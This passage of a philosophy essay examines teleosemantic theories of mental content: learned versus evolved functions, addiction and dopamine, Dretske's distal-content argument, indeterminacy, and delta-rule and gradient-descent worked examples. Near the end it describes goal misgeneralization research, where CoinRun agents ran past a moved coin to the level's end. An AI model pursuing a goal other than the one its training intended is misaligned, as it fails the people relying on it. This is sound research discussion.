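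Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald offer another argument that these words have meaning. They compare a language model to a photocopier, whose copies of a book have meaning although the machine has no intentions. They argue that a model's words get their meaning from the text it learned from, partly because the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts contained the same patterns of words as ours, a model trained on them would produce exactly the same output, so the model isn't sensitive to intelligibility as such.

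This may be a good reply to Lederman and Mahowald, but it doesn't refute Mandelkern and Linzen. They use Putnam's example of Twin Earth, where a liquid that looks and tastes like water has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there could have said the same things we say about "water" while referring to this other liquid. The same output can likewise refer to different things if it continues different practices.

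Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen connected to his brain. If he learns to use the screen as other people do, he seems able to refer to Peano despite his isolation. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks reference requires seeing or touching things. It is less persuasive against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because Izzy is a person and we naturally assume that he intends to say something.

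On Millikan's account, reference may not require much of whatever produces the words. A parrot that has learned to say "Open the door" produces copies of English words, and those words keep their function even if the parrot doesn't know what they are for. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise distinguish whether a language model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

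## Whether learned functions depend on evolved ones

Animals need an evolved brain to learn, so evolution is among the causes of everything they learn. This leaves open whether a learned state also gets its function from evolution, or whether the animal's own experience can supply one. Similarly, a parrot can copy English words only because of how parrots evolved, but on Millikan's account the words get their functions from the people who have used them.

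### The redundancy argument

Garson and Papineau discuss an argument that would make their theory of learning unnecessary. It has four premises:

1. Natural selection favoured operant conditioning because it adapted animals' behaviour to their surroundings.
2. The products of an evolved mechanism inherit functions from it.
3. The functions that learned states inherit from conditioning already settle what those states represent.
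4. If one source of functions already settles this, another source of the same functions adds nothing.

According to this argument, selection during an animal's life adds nothing to a theory of content. Its proponents can agree that one of the rat's synapses outlasted the other. But conditioning evolved to make animals repeat whatever has brought them food or other rewards, so the surviving synapse inherits the function of making the rat feed when it sees something red, and its activity represents that something edible is there. Garson and Papineau derived the same content from the competition between the synapses.

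They point out that even if the argument is sound, teleosemantics can still explain how animals represent new things. They also deny that the synapse's function is merely derived from an evolved one, since they see no reason to privilege genes that leave copies over synapses that outlast their rivals.

This is a good reason to think that selection during life *can* create functions, but it doesn't show that a theory of content needs it to. Premise 4 could equally count against inheritance, since the competition between synapses would make the inherited function unnecessary. However, Garson and Papineau need inheritance, because they use it to explain the dog that learns to expect food after a bell. Inheritance can also cover the rat, which is the only one of the two cases that selection covers. A theorist who wants a single source of learned functions should therefore prefer inheritance,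 unless selection gives some learned states functions that they could not have inherited.

Garson and Papineau concede that such cases are hard to find. Their other example of selection during life is the immune system, which makes more of whichever antibodies bind to an infection. An antibody against a new virus has the function of binding to that virus. We could say that it has this function because it multiplied faster than other antibodies, or because the immune system evolved to produce antibodies against whatever infects the body.

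### Drugs and dopamine

Garson and Papineau use addiction to separate the two accounts. Cocaine, nicotine, alcohol and several other drugs release dopamine without the unexpected reward that normally triggers it, and so reinforce whatever behaviour led to taking them. Garson and Papineau say these drugs "short-circuit" the normal mechanism, and cite a 2015 chapter by Patrick Butlin and Papineau, "Normal and Addictive Desires".

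Garson notes that some drugs release much more dopamine than food or sex does. If dopamine signals unexpected rewards, the signal should shrink as an animal comes to expect its food, but a drug may keep triggering it. *Reconciling the Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains that, on this theory, the value the brain assigns to taking the drug keeps rising.

Garson and Papineau regard the short-circuited system as a "rogue" selection mechanism, which favours behaviours that release dopamine whether or not they bring any biological benefit. Drug seeking therefore has the function of getting the drug. They argue that it could not have inherited this function from the evolved function of conditioning, because conditioning evolved to make people repeat what has brought them biological rewards, and taking the drug brought none.

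Roloff replies that drug seeking can inherit functions, because Millikan allows products to inherit functions even from mechanisms working in abnormal conditions. When someone takes a drug, the dopamine has an unusual cause, but it strengthens recently active synapses just as it does after a meal.

This shows that the strengthened synapses can inherit some functions, but not that they inherit the function of getting the drug. If conditioning is supposed to make people repeat only what has brought them biological rewards, it is not supposed to make them repeat drug taking. Likewise, the mistaken bee's dance could not have inherited the function of sending workers in the wrong direction.

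Roloff could avoid this problem by describing conditioning differently. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, suggests that conditioning follows the evolved rule "do whatever gets reinforced", and that the reinforcer could be pleasure, escape from pain or perhaps a chemical in the brain. If dopamine is the reinforcer, a person who keeps taking a drug is following the rule, and the habit can inherit its function from conditioning. In this case, conditioning fails to perform the more distant function that explains why the rule evolved, which Artiga takes to be increasing the animal's fitness.

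Garson and Papineau could answer that dopamine release would not have benefited our ancestors if it had not usually followed real rewards. But a mechanism can have both an intermediate step and the end result as functions. The heart, for example, has the functions of contracting and of circulating the blood. So it seems legitimate to describe the function of conditioning in terms of either dopamine release or real rewards, and addiction is less decisive than Garson and Papineau suggest.

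### What a smoker's state represents

Suppose a smoker sees a packet of cigarettes and reaches for it. Garson and Papineau discuss only the function of such behaviour, but we can work out a content for the smoker's representation by the method Papineau applied to the frog.

If a smoker's reaching for a packet has the function of releasing dopamine, it succeeds only if the packet contains cigarettes. The state that makes the smoker reach therefore represents that cigarettes are there, and it is true if the packet is full. If reaching has only the inherited function of bringing a biological reward, the state represents that something biologically rewarding is there, which is false even if the packet is full.

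It seems wrong to call the smoker's state false when the packet is full, because the state guides the smoker's hand to cigarettes and would mislead if the packet were empty. Defenders of inheritance can accept this if they adopt Artiga's description of conditioning, since the state could then inherit the function of getting whatever has released dopamine.

But the idea that a full packet involves an error is also partly right. The dopamine signal plausibly evolved to indicate that an outcome was better than expected. Nicotine triggers it when nothing good has happened, so the signal misrepresents the outcome. This is compatible with both accounts, because the signal is innate. They differ only on the learned state that the signal strengthens.

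The rogue mechanism also creates a difficulty for Garson and Papineau's account of ordinary learning. They accept that it operates even when the reward is real, since food releases dopamine too. The rat's feeding would then have the function of releasing dopamine as well as providing nutrition. They say this extra function usually goes unnoticed because both mechanisms select the same behaviour. But we would then need a reason to say that the rat represents food and not just something that will release dopamine.

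### Malfunction or new function

Roloff denies that anything is broken when a drug releases dopamine. The synapses respond to the dopamine as they should, but in circumstances that conditioning did not evolve to deal with. This counts against explaining addiction as a malfunction, which may seem simpler because it doesn't attribute any new function to drug seeking.

Addiction researchers also disagree about whether addiction involves brain dysfunction. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium Special Issue on The Biology of Desire by Marc Lewis* concerns Lewis's view that the brain changes in addiction are normal results of experience, not signs of disease. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks there is some dysfunction alongside largely normal brain function.

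Some of the longer-term effects look more like malfunctions. Garson notes that people who become addicted typically lose pleasure in things they used to enjoy. If someone's reward system no longer responds properly to food, even with no drug in the body, the fault lies in the system, not its surroundings.

But a behaviour could acquire a new function even if the reward system malfunctioned. Garson describes addiction as a possible conflict between levels of selection. Smoking may have exactly the effect that reinforced it in a particular smoker, even though it may reduce fitness and the reward system evolved to encourage behaviour that increases fitness.

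The new function also explains something that the malfunction doesn't. If we say only that the dopamine system isn't doing what it evolved to do, we have not explained why this person smokes and another drinks. Garson thinks that a drug habit can have several functions, depending on what reinforced it in that individual. It might have relieved boredom or social anxiety, or helped someone to join a group. Finding out which of these mattered could help in choosing a treatment. (In their later paper, Garson and Papineau say that drugs reinforce behaviour independently of how they make people feel, which would make relief less important.)

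Drug seeking can have a new function only if a real selection process gives it one. Garson argues that drug seeking becomes more common at the expense of other behaviour, and that this is enough to give it a function even if the underlying synapses do not compete. He accepts that nobody knows whether they do. Roloff leaves open whether the hijacked system really selects, and thinks the hardest part would be identifying the population in which selection takes place.

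So if Garson is right about selection among behaviours, the drug seeking itself seems to me better described as a new function than as a malfunction. "Malfunction" fits any lasting damage to the reward system. The misleading dopamine signal is an error, but it need not involve a new function or a malfunction.

### Learning from coincidence

Superstitious behaviour creates the opposite problem. Suppose a feeder gives a pigeon food at regular intervals, whatever the pigeon does. If the pigeon happens to be turning left when the food arrives, it may start to turn left more often. It is then more likely to be turning left when the next food arrives, which strengthens the habit further. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons seemed to acquire habits this way.

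A pigeon's habit of turning left has been reinforced, although turning left has never brought it any food. On the generalised selected-effects theory, the habit's function must be an effect that helped it outlast other behaviours. Getting food was never an effect of the habit, so it can't be the function. Shea's account of learning gives the same result, since the pigeon's behaviour did not produce the outcome that reinforced it.

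On the inheritance view, however, the state behind the pigeon's habit can falsely represent that turning left will bring food, as with the dog and the church bell. This seems a better description than saying that the state represents nothing. Garson and Papineau can accept this description, since they allow inheritance in other cases, but only because conditioning evolved.

The example also counts against Artiga's claim that a reinforced behaviour has acquired a new function. By Artiga's own definition, a thing has a function only if earlier things of its kind actually had the relevant effect. The food reinforced the pigeon's turning, but no turn ever produced food.

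Carolyn Price uses a different sort of mistake to argue that learning never creates new functions of its own. Artiga illustrates her argument with two mice. Frederick eats some aconite, a poisonous plant, falls ill and learns to avoid it. Natasha eats some blackberries and falls ill, but only because acid rain fell on them that morning. She learns to avoid blackberries, although they are the most nutritious fruit in her diet. The two mice learned in the same way, so the learning process alone can't explain why Natasha's lesson was a mistake and Frederick's was not.

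Artiga explains the difference with two evolved functions. Mice that fall ill after eating something avoid whatever smells like it. Natural selection favoured this tendency because it often kept mice away from poison. Natasha behaves this way too, but avoiding blackberries doesn't protect her from poison, because they are normally harmless. In this case, the standard for judging her behaviour comes entirely from evolved functions.

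Artiga does not think the same is true of all learning. He describes a rat, Eric, who gets food when he presses a lever while a light is on. Evolution gave him no rule about levers or lights. Eric would have learned to somersault if that had brought him food, and he would have learned to press the lever for another reward. Artiga concludes that conditioning has the evolved function of giving animals new functions through selection during their lives.

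If he is right, selection and inheritance need not conflict. Because of the evolved function, Eric is supposed to do whatever gets reinforced, and his history of reinforcement determines what that is. Premise 3 of the redundancy argument is then true only if we include this history in our description of what Eric's state inherits. Millikan can include it, just as she includes the colour of the chameleon's background. But selection among Eric's behaviours isn't redundant, because without it there would be nothing specific that he is supposed to do.

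### A learner without ancestors

A rat that came into existence by chance, with the same structure as an ordinary rat, could still learn to eat red things and ignore blue ones. Its conditioning mechanism would have no evolved function, so the first premise of the redundancy argument would be false of this rat. Roloff accepts that new traits can inherit functions only from mechanisms that already have them. The rat's surviving synapse would therefore inherit no function on Millikan's theory, but on Garson and Papineau's theory it would still acquire one by outlasting the competing synapse.

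It is less clear that the synapse's activity would represent food. Garson and Papineau's explanation of this content relied on the evolved purpose of feeding, and the new rat's feeding movements have no evolved purpose. Its synapse outlasted the other because it caused feeding that led to a reward, and the reward may have had its effect simply by releasing dopamine. So the synapse could have a function that does not depend on evolution, while its activity represents only that something rewarding is there. Shea might argue that the activity still represents food because food also keeps the rat alive.

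Classical conditioning would make this rat differ even more from ordinary animals. If the rat learned to expect food after a bell, the new connection would have no function on Garson and Papineau's account, because it would neither have been selected over a rival nor have inherited a function. Some of the rat's learned states would then have content and others would not, even though both kinds guided its behaviour equally well.

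Papineau gives little weight to imaginary creatures such as Swampman, so he can't rely much on the chance rat in his case against inheritance. Addiction is a less clear example, but it is more useful to him because it is real.

### Four ways for content to differ in kind

The claim that learned content differs in kind from evolved content could mean that it has a different *source*. An animal's own history would then determine the standard for its learned states, and its ancestors' history the standard for its innate ones. The cases of addiction and the chance rat give some support to the idea that experience can create functions of its own, while Natasha's case shows that evolved functions can still provide the standard for something learned. But standards from different sources can still be of the same kind. A club may get one rule from its founders and another from a vote of its current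 members, and someone who breaks either has broken a rule in the same sense.

The claim could also concern explanatory role, as it does for Dretske, who held that content explains what an individual does only if the individual has learned. The effects that smoking had on the smoker help to explain the habit, but the inherited function of bringing a biological reward doesn't, because smoking never brought one. This gives Dretske some support, but the example compares two functions of a single learned state, so it doesn't settle whether an innate state's content can explain behaviour.

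A third possibility is that learned contents are more *determinate*, meaning that the facts do more to settle what they are. Addiction gives no reason to expect this, because smoking got the smoker cigarettes, released dopamine and perhaps relieved boredom, and reinforcement followed all three.

Finally, learned content might be more open to revision, though some learned states are very hard to change. Eric will gradually stop pressing the lever if it stops bringing food, whereas a moth that dives when it hears a bat can't learn that diving is useless. But many animals, including people, can acquire an aversion to a food from one bad experience, and Artiga cites evidence that conscious effort doesn't prevent this. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, point out that people addicted to alcohol or heroin often relapse long after withdrawal is over. They may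 want the drug intensely while seeing nothing good in it. Such a desire comes from experience, yet it can be harder to change than an innate startle response, which often fades when a harmless noise is repeated.

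## How far reinforcement settles what a state represents

The history of even a simple learned state fits more than one content. Suppose a young bird lives in a wood where everything red is edible and everything edible is red. It pecks at a red berry, finds it sweet, and after a few more berries pecks whenever it sees one. It now has an internal state, R, that occurs when a berry is in view and makes the bird peck. Whenever R led the bird to food, there was a berry in front of it and a berry-shaped pattern of light on its retina. The berry was both red and edible. Eating it gave the bird a meal and then nourishment, and released the dopamine that strengthens connections in the bird's brain.

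This history doesn't settle what R represents. R might represent the berry or only the pattern on the retina. If it represents the berry, it might represent it as red or as edible. If the content depends on what the bird gains by pecking, the gain could be the meal, the nourishment or the dopamine. Artiga says in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that a theory suffers from indeterminacy if it allows many contents where science and common sense recognise only one. In 1986, Dretske tied determinate content to learning because he thought learning could at least settle the question about the retina.

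### The retina or the berry

A red bead can produce the same pattern on the bird's retina as a berry does. If R represents a berry, the bird is mistaken when it sees the bead and pecks. If R represents only the pattern, the bird makes no mistake, because the pattern is there. The rewards don't obviously settle which one R represents. R came to control pecking because it indicated a berry, but it indicated a berry only by indicating the pattern.

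To illustrate the problem, Dretske described marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north and so guide them down to sediment with very little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like what Dretske called "nature's way of making a mistake". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can just as well say that the magnets' function is to indicate the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly and misrepresented nothing.

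Dretske concluded that a creature with only one way of detecting a distant condition has no clear capacity to misrepresent it. He then considered creatures with more than one. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by the dimness of the light, and either sign produced the same internal state, that state would not represent the magnetic field or dim light in particular. But it could still have the function of indicating *a magnetic field or dim light*, which is a nearer condition than the sediment, so having two signs does not establish that the state represents the sediment.

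His solution was that some animals can keep adding to the list of signs. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. If it can also learn to recognise their smell, the argument goes like this:

1. The sight, the sound and the smell of a snake can each produce the rat's internal state, so the state does not represent any one of them in particular.
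2. The state could represent *this sight or this sound or this smell* only if the list of signs were fixed.
3. The list isn't fixed, because the rat can learn any number of new signs.
4. The one condition that the state has the function of indicating throughout is therefore that a snake is there.

The same could be true of the bird. It might learn that a certain scent or another bird's call leads to berries, and each new sign would come to control its behaviour only if berries followed. The berries would explain why these signs, and no others, controlled its behaviour.

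### Whether an open list is enough

Barry Loewer, Daniel Dennett and Neander have all criticised details of Dretske's argument, though Garson thinks it survives. One natural objection is that the list of signs is finite. A kangaroo rat learns only so many signs of snakes before it dies, and only so many will make it flee at any given moment. We could write down every sign it ever used, and the rat's state could then represent that one of the signs on the list was present.

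Garson replies that content has to match function, and that no mechanism in kangaroo rats has the function of responding to that particular list. The rats share a mechanism for responding to *whatever* signs each has learned, and the actual list depends on what an individual rat happened to experience. He thinks Dretske created his own problem by speaking of a content that stays the same over time, as if the state also had another content that kept changing.

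This reply is plausible if the functions come from evolution, but it doesn't fit well with Garson's own view that learning can create new functions too. On that view, when the rat learns the smell of a snake, the new connection should acquire the function of making the rat flee in response to that smell. The rat's brain would gain one such function for each sign it learned. To explain why the rat represents the snake rather than these signs, Garson has to appeal to what the learning mechanism evolved to do, so learning would make content determinate only with the help of an evolved function.

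Dretske's argument also does not cover animals that cannot learn new signs. The philosopher Peter Schulte offers a solution that does, based on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a fixed property of an object while the stimulation it produces varies. Toads have midbrain cells, called T5(2) cells, that respond to worm-like objects. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, repeats Schulte's example of an object one centimetre high, which takes up 2 degrees of the toad's visual field when it is far away and 32 degrees when it is close. The cells respond in both cases. A worm-like object was present each time toads caught something, but no single retinal pattern was, so Schulte concludes that the cells represent the object. To rule out a long list of retinal patterns as the content, he adds that a state represents the least disjunctive of its normal causes,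 meaning the one least like a list joined by "or".

Garson objects that constancy is only one way for many different stimuli to lead to a single state. Dretske's argument covers all such states, including those that sight, sound and touch can each produce, and Schulte gives no reason to consider only those that belong to a single sense. Garson also thinks the rule against lists is ad hoc. Dretske didn't need one, because he could point out that some animals have no fixed list. Schulte has since defended his position, and one point in its favour is that he set out to explain only sensory perception, much of which is innate. A toad that can't learn a new sign for worms, for example, still seems able to make a mistake about a worm.

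Balthazar doubts that constancy solves the problem even for perception. The light that reaches the eye depends on both an object's surface and the light falling on it. A pale berry that reflects 80 per cent of a dim light of 10 units sends 8 units to the eye, and so does a dark berry that reflects 20 per cent of a bright light of 40 units. The visual system has to separate the two causes, and Balthazar argues that, because of how it does this, some nearer condition was also present on every successful occasion. That condition would be as good a candidate for the content as the berry's colour.

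He adds, as a minor point, that constancy helps Schulte only if animals actually used it while the state was acquiring its function. If an animal's ancestors had always seen a given colour in the same light, one pattern of stimulation would have accompanied every success. That is unlikely over thousands of generations, but the point matters more for learning, because a bird may learn about berries from only three or four, all seen at the same distance on the same afternoon. Its own training would then contain very little variation, and only the longer history of its visual system could show that R tracks berries and not one particular pattern of stimulation.

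Theories that start from the consumer avoid most of these difficulties. The bird's pecking succeeded because there was a berry in front of it, so on Millikan's theory R represents something about the berry, whether or not the bird can learn other signs. The bird would not have pecked without the pattern on its retina, but Artiga points out that on this theory content depends on what else was necessary for the behaviour to succeed, given that R occurred. The pattern matters only because it produces R, so R does not represent it. This seems the best answer to the problem of distance, and it works equally well for learned and innate states.

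Neander needs a different answer, because she bases content on what the producer of a state has the function of responding to. She proposes that the visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to objects, so its states represent the objects. Schulte replies with imaginary insects that turn red when they eat potassium. If toads evolved to snap only at the red ones because they need potassium, they respond to redness as a means of responding to potassium. By Neander's rule, the toad's state would represent potassium, although she thinks that vision represents visible properties such as shape and colour. Garson says that the problem is really about which of the insect's properties the toad's state represents, not about distance, since everyone agrees that the state is about the insect.

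### Red or edible

The same question arises about the bird and its berries. Every red thing the bird pecked at was edible, so it would have received the same rewards whether it was learning to peck at red things or at edible things. Fodor raised this difficulty for natural selection in 1990. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that all and only the small dark moving things near a frog are flies. If snapping at flies helped frogs, snapping at small dark moving things helped them just as much, so we can't tell from their success which of these the frog's state represents. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini compared natural selection with Skinner's theory of reinforcement and argued that neither can distinguish between properties that always occur together.

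Fodor is right that a record of which pecks brought food cannot distinguish red from edible, but two properties that always occur together can still have different effects. Balthazar explains how Neander tests for this in toads. A strip of cardboard that moves like a worm activates the toad's T5(2) cells, while food of the wrong shape or movement does not. The cells therefore respond to the shape and movement of a worm and not to its food value. Similarly, the bird's visual system responds to a berry's redness, while only the berry's edibility explains why pecking at it provides a meal. This difference was present during the bird's training even if every red thing it met was edible.

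The main problem is that learning depended on both redness, which explains why R occurred, and edibility, which explains why acting on R succeeded. Neander gives priority to the property that causes the state. She argues that a visual system can't have been selected for a sensitivity it never had, and that no visual system responds to food value as such. Millikan instead gives priority to the property that makes the behaviour succeed.

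Consumer-based theories also leave more candidate contents open than they first appear to. Artiga discusses dragonflies, which catch their prey in 95 per cent of attempts. Certain dragonfly neurons fire only when a target about 1 to 2 degrees across moves in the right direction. If we assume, for simplicity, that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, these neurons might represent a mosquito, something nutritious or a black dot. Millikan can exclude background conditions such as gravity because she considers only what is essential to explaining the dragonfly's success. But that explanation could reasonably mention that mosquitoes are nutritious, small enough to catch and not poisonous. Artiga concludes that Millikan's theory solves the problem of distance but doesn't settle which of these candidates the neurons represent.

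Some philosophers have tried to include several of these properties in the content. Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving frog food. Manolo Martínez proposes that it represents the natural kind, something like a fly, that explains why these properties occur together. Artiga warns that a theory shouldn't achieve determinacy at the cost of plausibility. He repeats Neander's remark that a theory on which every mental state represented that today is Tuesday would be terrible, even though the contents it gave would be perfectly determinate.

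The differences become clearer if we suppose that someone brings two new objects into the bird's wood. One is a red wax berry. The other is an edible green berry of another species, which looks red because it is under a red lamp. The bird pecks at both, so R has occurred in response to both. The main theories judge its two responses as follows:

| Theory | What R represents | With the wax berry | With the green berry |
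|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan: what the consumer needs | food is there | false | true |
| Neander: what the producer responds to | something red is there | true | false |
| Shea: what explains the success most directly | food is there | false | true |
| Agar: all the relevant properties | red food is there | false | false |
| Martínez: the kind behind those properties | a berry of the usual species is there | false | false |

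These theories differ on what R represents, even though the bird and its training are the same. Millikan and Shea reach the same result for different reasons. Shea rules out red as the content because R's correlation with red things helps explain the bird's success only if we add that red things in the wood are edible.

Some of the disagreement might disappear if more than one state lies between the bird's eye and its beak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream theories of vision hold that the brain represents the visible features of objects before it represents properties that matter for survival. A visual state might therefore represent red, while a later state that prepares the bird to peck represents food. Reward would have given the later state its content without changing the earlier one. But this solution requires two states, and in a brain as simple as the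 one in Garson and Papineau's example, a single connection may do both jobs.

A person living in the same wood could notice that the berries were both red and edible, and wonder whether some red things elsewhere were inedible, but a bird with only R could not. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account misses necessary features of human representation. One of these may well be the ability to think separately about two properties that always go together, and it is hard to see how rewards alone could produce it.

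### The meal, the nourishment or the reward signal

If Millikan is right that R represents the berry as something that will make pecking succeed, we still have to say what counts as success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem for evolved functions, using Neander's example of antelopes. A change in the shape of their haemoglobin lets them absorb more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, find better pasture, stay healthier and leave more offspring. All these effects helped the new haemoglobin spread, so its function could be any of them or the whole series. The bird's peck likewise brings it a berry, then sugar in the blood, and eventually perhaps a better chance of surviving the winter.

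Papineau tried to solve this problem for desires by picking out their "specific function", which is roughly the first effect in the series that we can assign to the desire itself without analysing it into smaller parts. The specific function of a desire for food is to get food into the body, since extracting the nutrients is the function of the digestive system. On this view, the bird's pecking would succeed when the bird gets a meal. The proposal fits how biologists divide an animal into parts, but philosophers disagree about whether it completely solves the problem.

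It also doesn't clearly exclude the dopamine. The bird's reward signal branches off from the series of meal, nourishment and survival when the bird tastes the berry, rather than coming later in it. That signal strengthened the connection behind the pecking. Over evolutionary time, the reward system survived because it led animals to food, but during the bird's own life, pecking became more frequent because getting food released dopamine. If we look only at what happened during learning, we have at least as much reason to say that R represents *something that will release dopamine* as to say that it represents food.

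The two contents differ in whether they make R true when the berries are wax, soaked in a sweetener with no food value. The bird tastes them, its brain releases dopamine, and it keeps pecking. R is false if it represents food and true if it represents a source of dopamine, and nothing in the bird's behaviour suggests an error. (Addictive drugs raise the same question in real life.) Anyone who thinks R is false here can appeal to the evolved function of conditioning, which was to get animals to repeat what had really benefited them, but then the bird's experience has not fixed the content by itself.

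In other cases, learning gives the more plausible answer. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. Unknown to them, this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents that there are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it, and would eagerly walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

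Now suppose that each kimu learned to climb the hill because seeing red was rewarding. Escaping the snorf kept it alive, but the kimu never knew it had escaped, so escaping didn't reward it or make it more likely to climb hills rather than do something else. If learning created the function, the state has the function of getting the kimu to see something red, and so it represents red, as Pietroski thinks it should. Learning excludes distant benefits that never affect the learner's behaviour, but it adds the reward signal, which is closer to the learner, as a new candidate for what the state represents. Learned content is therefore neither simply more nor simply less determinate than evolved content.

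Success also depends on things the bird can't detect. Pecking wouldn't have helped it if the berry had carried a disease or a cat had been waiting under the bush. Critics argue that Millikan's theory therefore makes such states represent something absurdly specific, such as healthy food with no predator nearby. She replies that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific representation only if it responded to signs of disease and predators, which it doesn't. But if the bird fell ill after eating berries with brown spots and learned to avoid them, it would have a state that occurred only for berries without spots, and it would be reasonable to give that state a more specific content.

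We might also accept that there is no single right answer. Dennett thinks this is harmless in simple creatures, and Papineau once thought that animals without beliefs and desires have no determinate contents, although he later changed his mind. More recently, Karl Bergman has argued that the indeterminacy in the frog's case resembles ordinary vagueness and needn't spread to human beliefs. Indeterminacy is easier to accept between a meal and nourishment, which seldom differ in practice, than between food and dopamine, because whether the bird is right or wrong each time it pecks the sweetened wax depends on which of those two its state represents.

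### What further training can separate

Training can sometimes separate two properties by presenting one without the other. The delta rule, which psychologists have used to model conditioning, lets us follow this step by step. Each cue has a weight, and the animal predicts reward by adding up the weights of the cues that are present. After each trial, the weight of every cue that was present changes by the same amount:

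*change in weight = learning rate × (actual reward − predicted reward)*

Suppose the bird's berries have a distinctive smell as well as a red colour, and the two cues are equally noticeable. Both weights start at 0, each berry brings a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The bird expects nothing from the first berry, so each weight rises by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The weights then add up to a prediction of 0.4 for the second berry, so each rises by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to reach 0.32. After many berries, both weights settle at 0.5, and learning stops because together they predict the reward exactly.

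But any two weights that add up to 1 would have predicted the outcome just as well. If the bird had started with a weight of 0.6 for red, the same training would have left it with 0.8 for red and 0.2 for the smell. If red had started at 1, the smell would have gained nothing, an effect psychologists call blocking. The rewards fix only the total, and the bird's starting weights determine how the cues share it. Fodor's charge is therefore partly right, because reinforcement alone did not distinguish the two cues, although the animal ended up with a definite response to each.

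Now someone scatters red wax berries with no smell and no food value. At the first one, the bird expects 0.5 and gets nothing, so the weight for red falls by 0.1 to 0.4. The weight for the smell doesn't change, because the smell wasn't there. If the bird found only wax berries from then on, the weight for red would fall to 0 and the weight for the smell would stay at 0.5. But if it also keeps finding real ones, the weight for the smell rises to make up the difference. The next real berry takes the weights to 0.42 for red and 0.52 for the smell. After fifty of each kind, in alternation, both weights are within 0.01 of their final values, which are 0 for red and 1 for the smell.

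The bird's response now depends on the smell rather than the colour, but the theories still differ on what R represents. On Neander's approach, R's content has changed because R now has a different cause. On Millikan's and Shea's, R represented food before and still does, and the bird has become better at detecting it. The weights show which signs the bird relies on, but we need a theory of content to determine whether it represents those signs or what they are signs of.

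More wax berries couldn't settle the other questions either. The smell is a nearer condition than the berry, so replacing the colour with the smell doesn't tell us whether R represents the berry or the stimulation it produces. The reward in the equation is whatever the brain's reward system registers, so the rule can't correct the bird for mistaking sweetener for food. If the wax berries had contained sweetener, the bird would have received the reward it expected, and the weight for red would not have fallen.

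### The coin at the end of the level

The same problem occurs in artificial learners. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies. The networks received a reward when the character reached a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different outcome from the one its training rewarded.

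Going to the coin and going to the end of the level had earned the same rewards, just as relying on colour and relying on smell had for the bird. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in a small proportion of the training levels, the character missed it less often in the tests. In those levels, as with the wax berries, the two behaviours no longer earned the same rewards, because running to the end didn't always bring one.

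Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended this work in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), comparing ordinary training, which chooses levels at random, with methods that look for levels on which the learner falls furthest short of the best possible score. A learner that pursues the wrong outcome will do badly on levels that separate that outcome from the right one, so these methods tend to find such levels and train on them. In simple grid worlds, the methods made goal misgeneralisation less likely but did not always prevent it. How well reinforcement separates two outcomes therefore depends on which situations the learner meets as well as on what earns a reward.

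The tests show that the original network's behaviour depended on the end of the level, much as the bird's first responses depended partly on the colour red, but they don't establish that the network represented the end and not the coin. During training, the character was rewarded for touching the coin, never for reaching the end by itself. A theory like Shea's, which bases content on what explains past success, would therefore favour the coin if the network's states have content at all, and the character's run to the end would be a mistake. A theory like Neander's would give more weight to the features of the level that the network had actually learned to respond to.

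## Whether gradient descent gives a trained network's states their content

The CoinRun networks, like the bird, learned from reward. A large language model instead starts by learning to predict the next word (strictly, the next *token*, which may be only part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. A method called gradient descent adjusts the model to improve its predictions. At this stage the model receives no rewards and doesn't try out different answers to see which works best. So if content requires a history of selection, it is unclear whether this training can give the model's states content.

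### One update of each kind

A neural network consists of many simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its *weights*. An input activates the units to different degrees, and this pattern of activity is the internal state that might represent something. Training changes the weights, and so changes which states occur and what they lead to.

The *loss* is a number that measures how bad the network's output was. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

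Suppose a very small network has to complete the sentence "The capital of Poland is ...", and can choose only between "Warsaw" and "Kraków". It has a single weight, *w*, and gives "Warsaw" this probability:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))*

At first *w* is 0, so *p* is 0.5. The next word in the training text is "Warsaw", and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of *p*, which is 0.69. Raising *w* would lower the loss at a rate of 1 − *p*, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the method therefore raises *w* from 0 to 0.5. The probability of "Warsaw" is now 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. (The delta rule that described the bird and its berries is also gradient descent, with half the square of the prediction error as the loss.)

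*Policy-gradient* methods apply a similar calculation to rewards. The network picks an answer at random, according to its current probabilities, and receives a reward. The weight then changes by this amount:

*change in w = learning rate × reward × slope*

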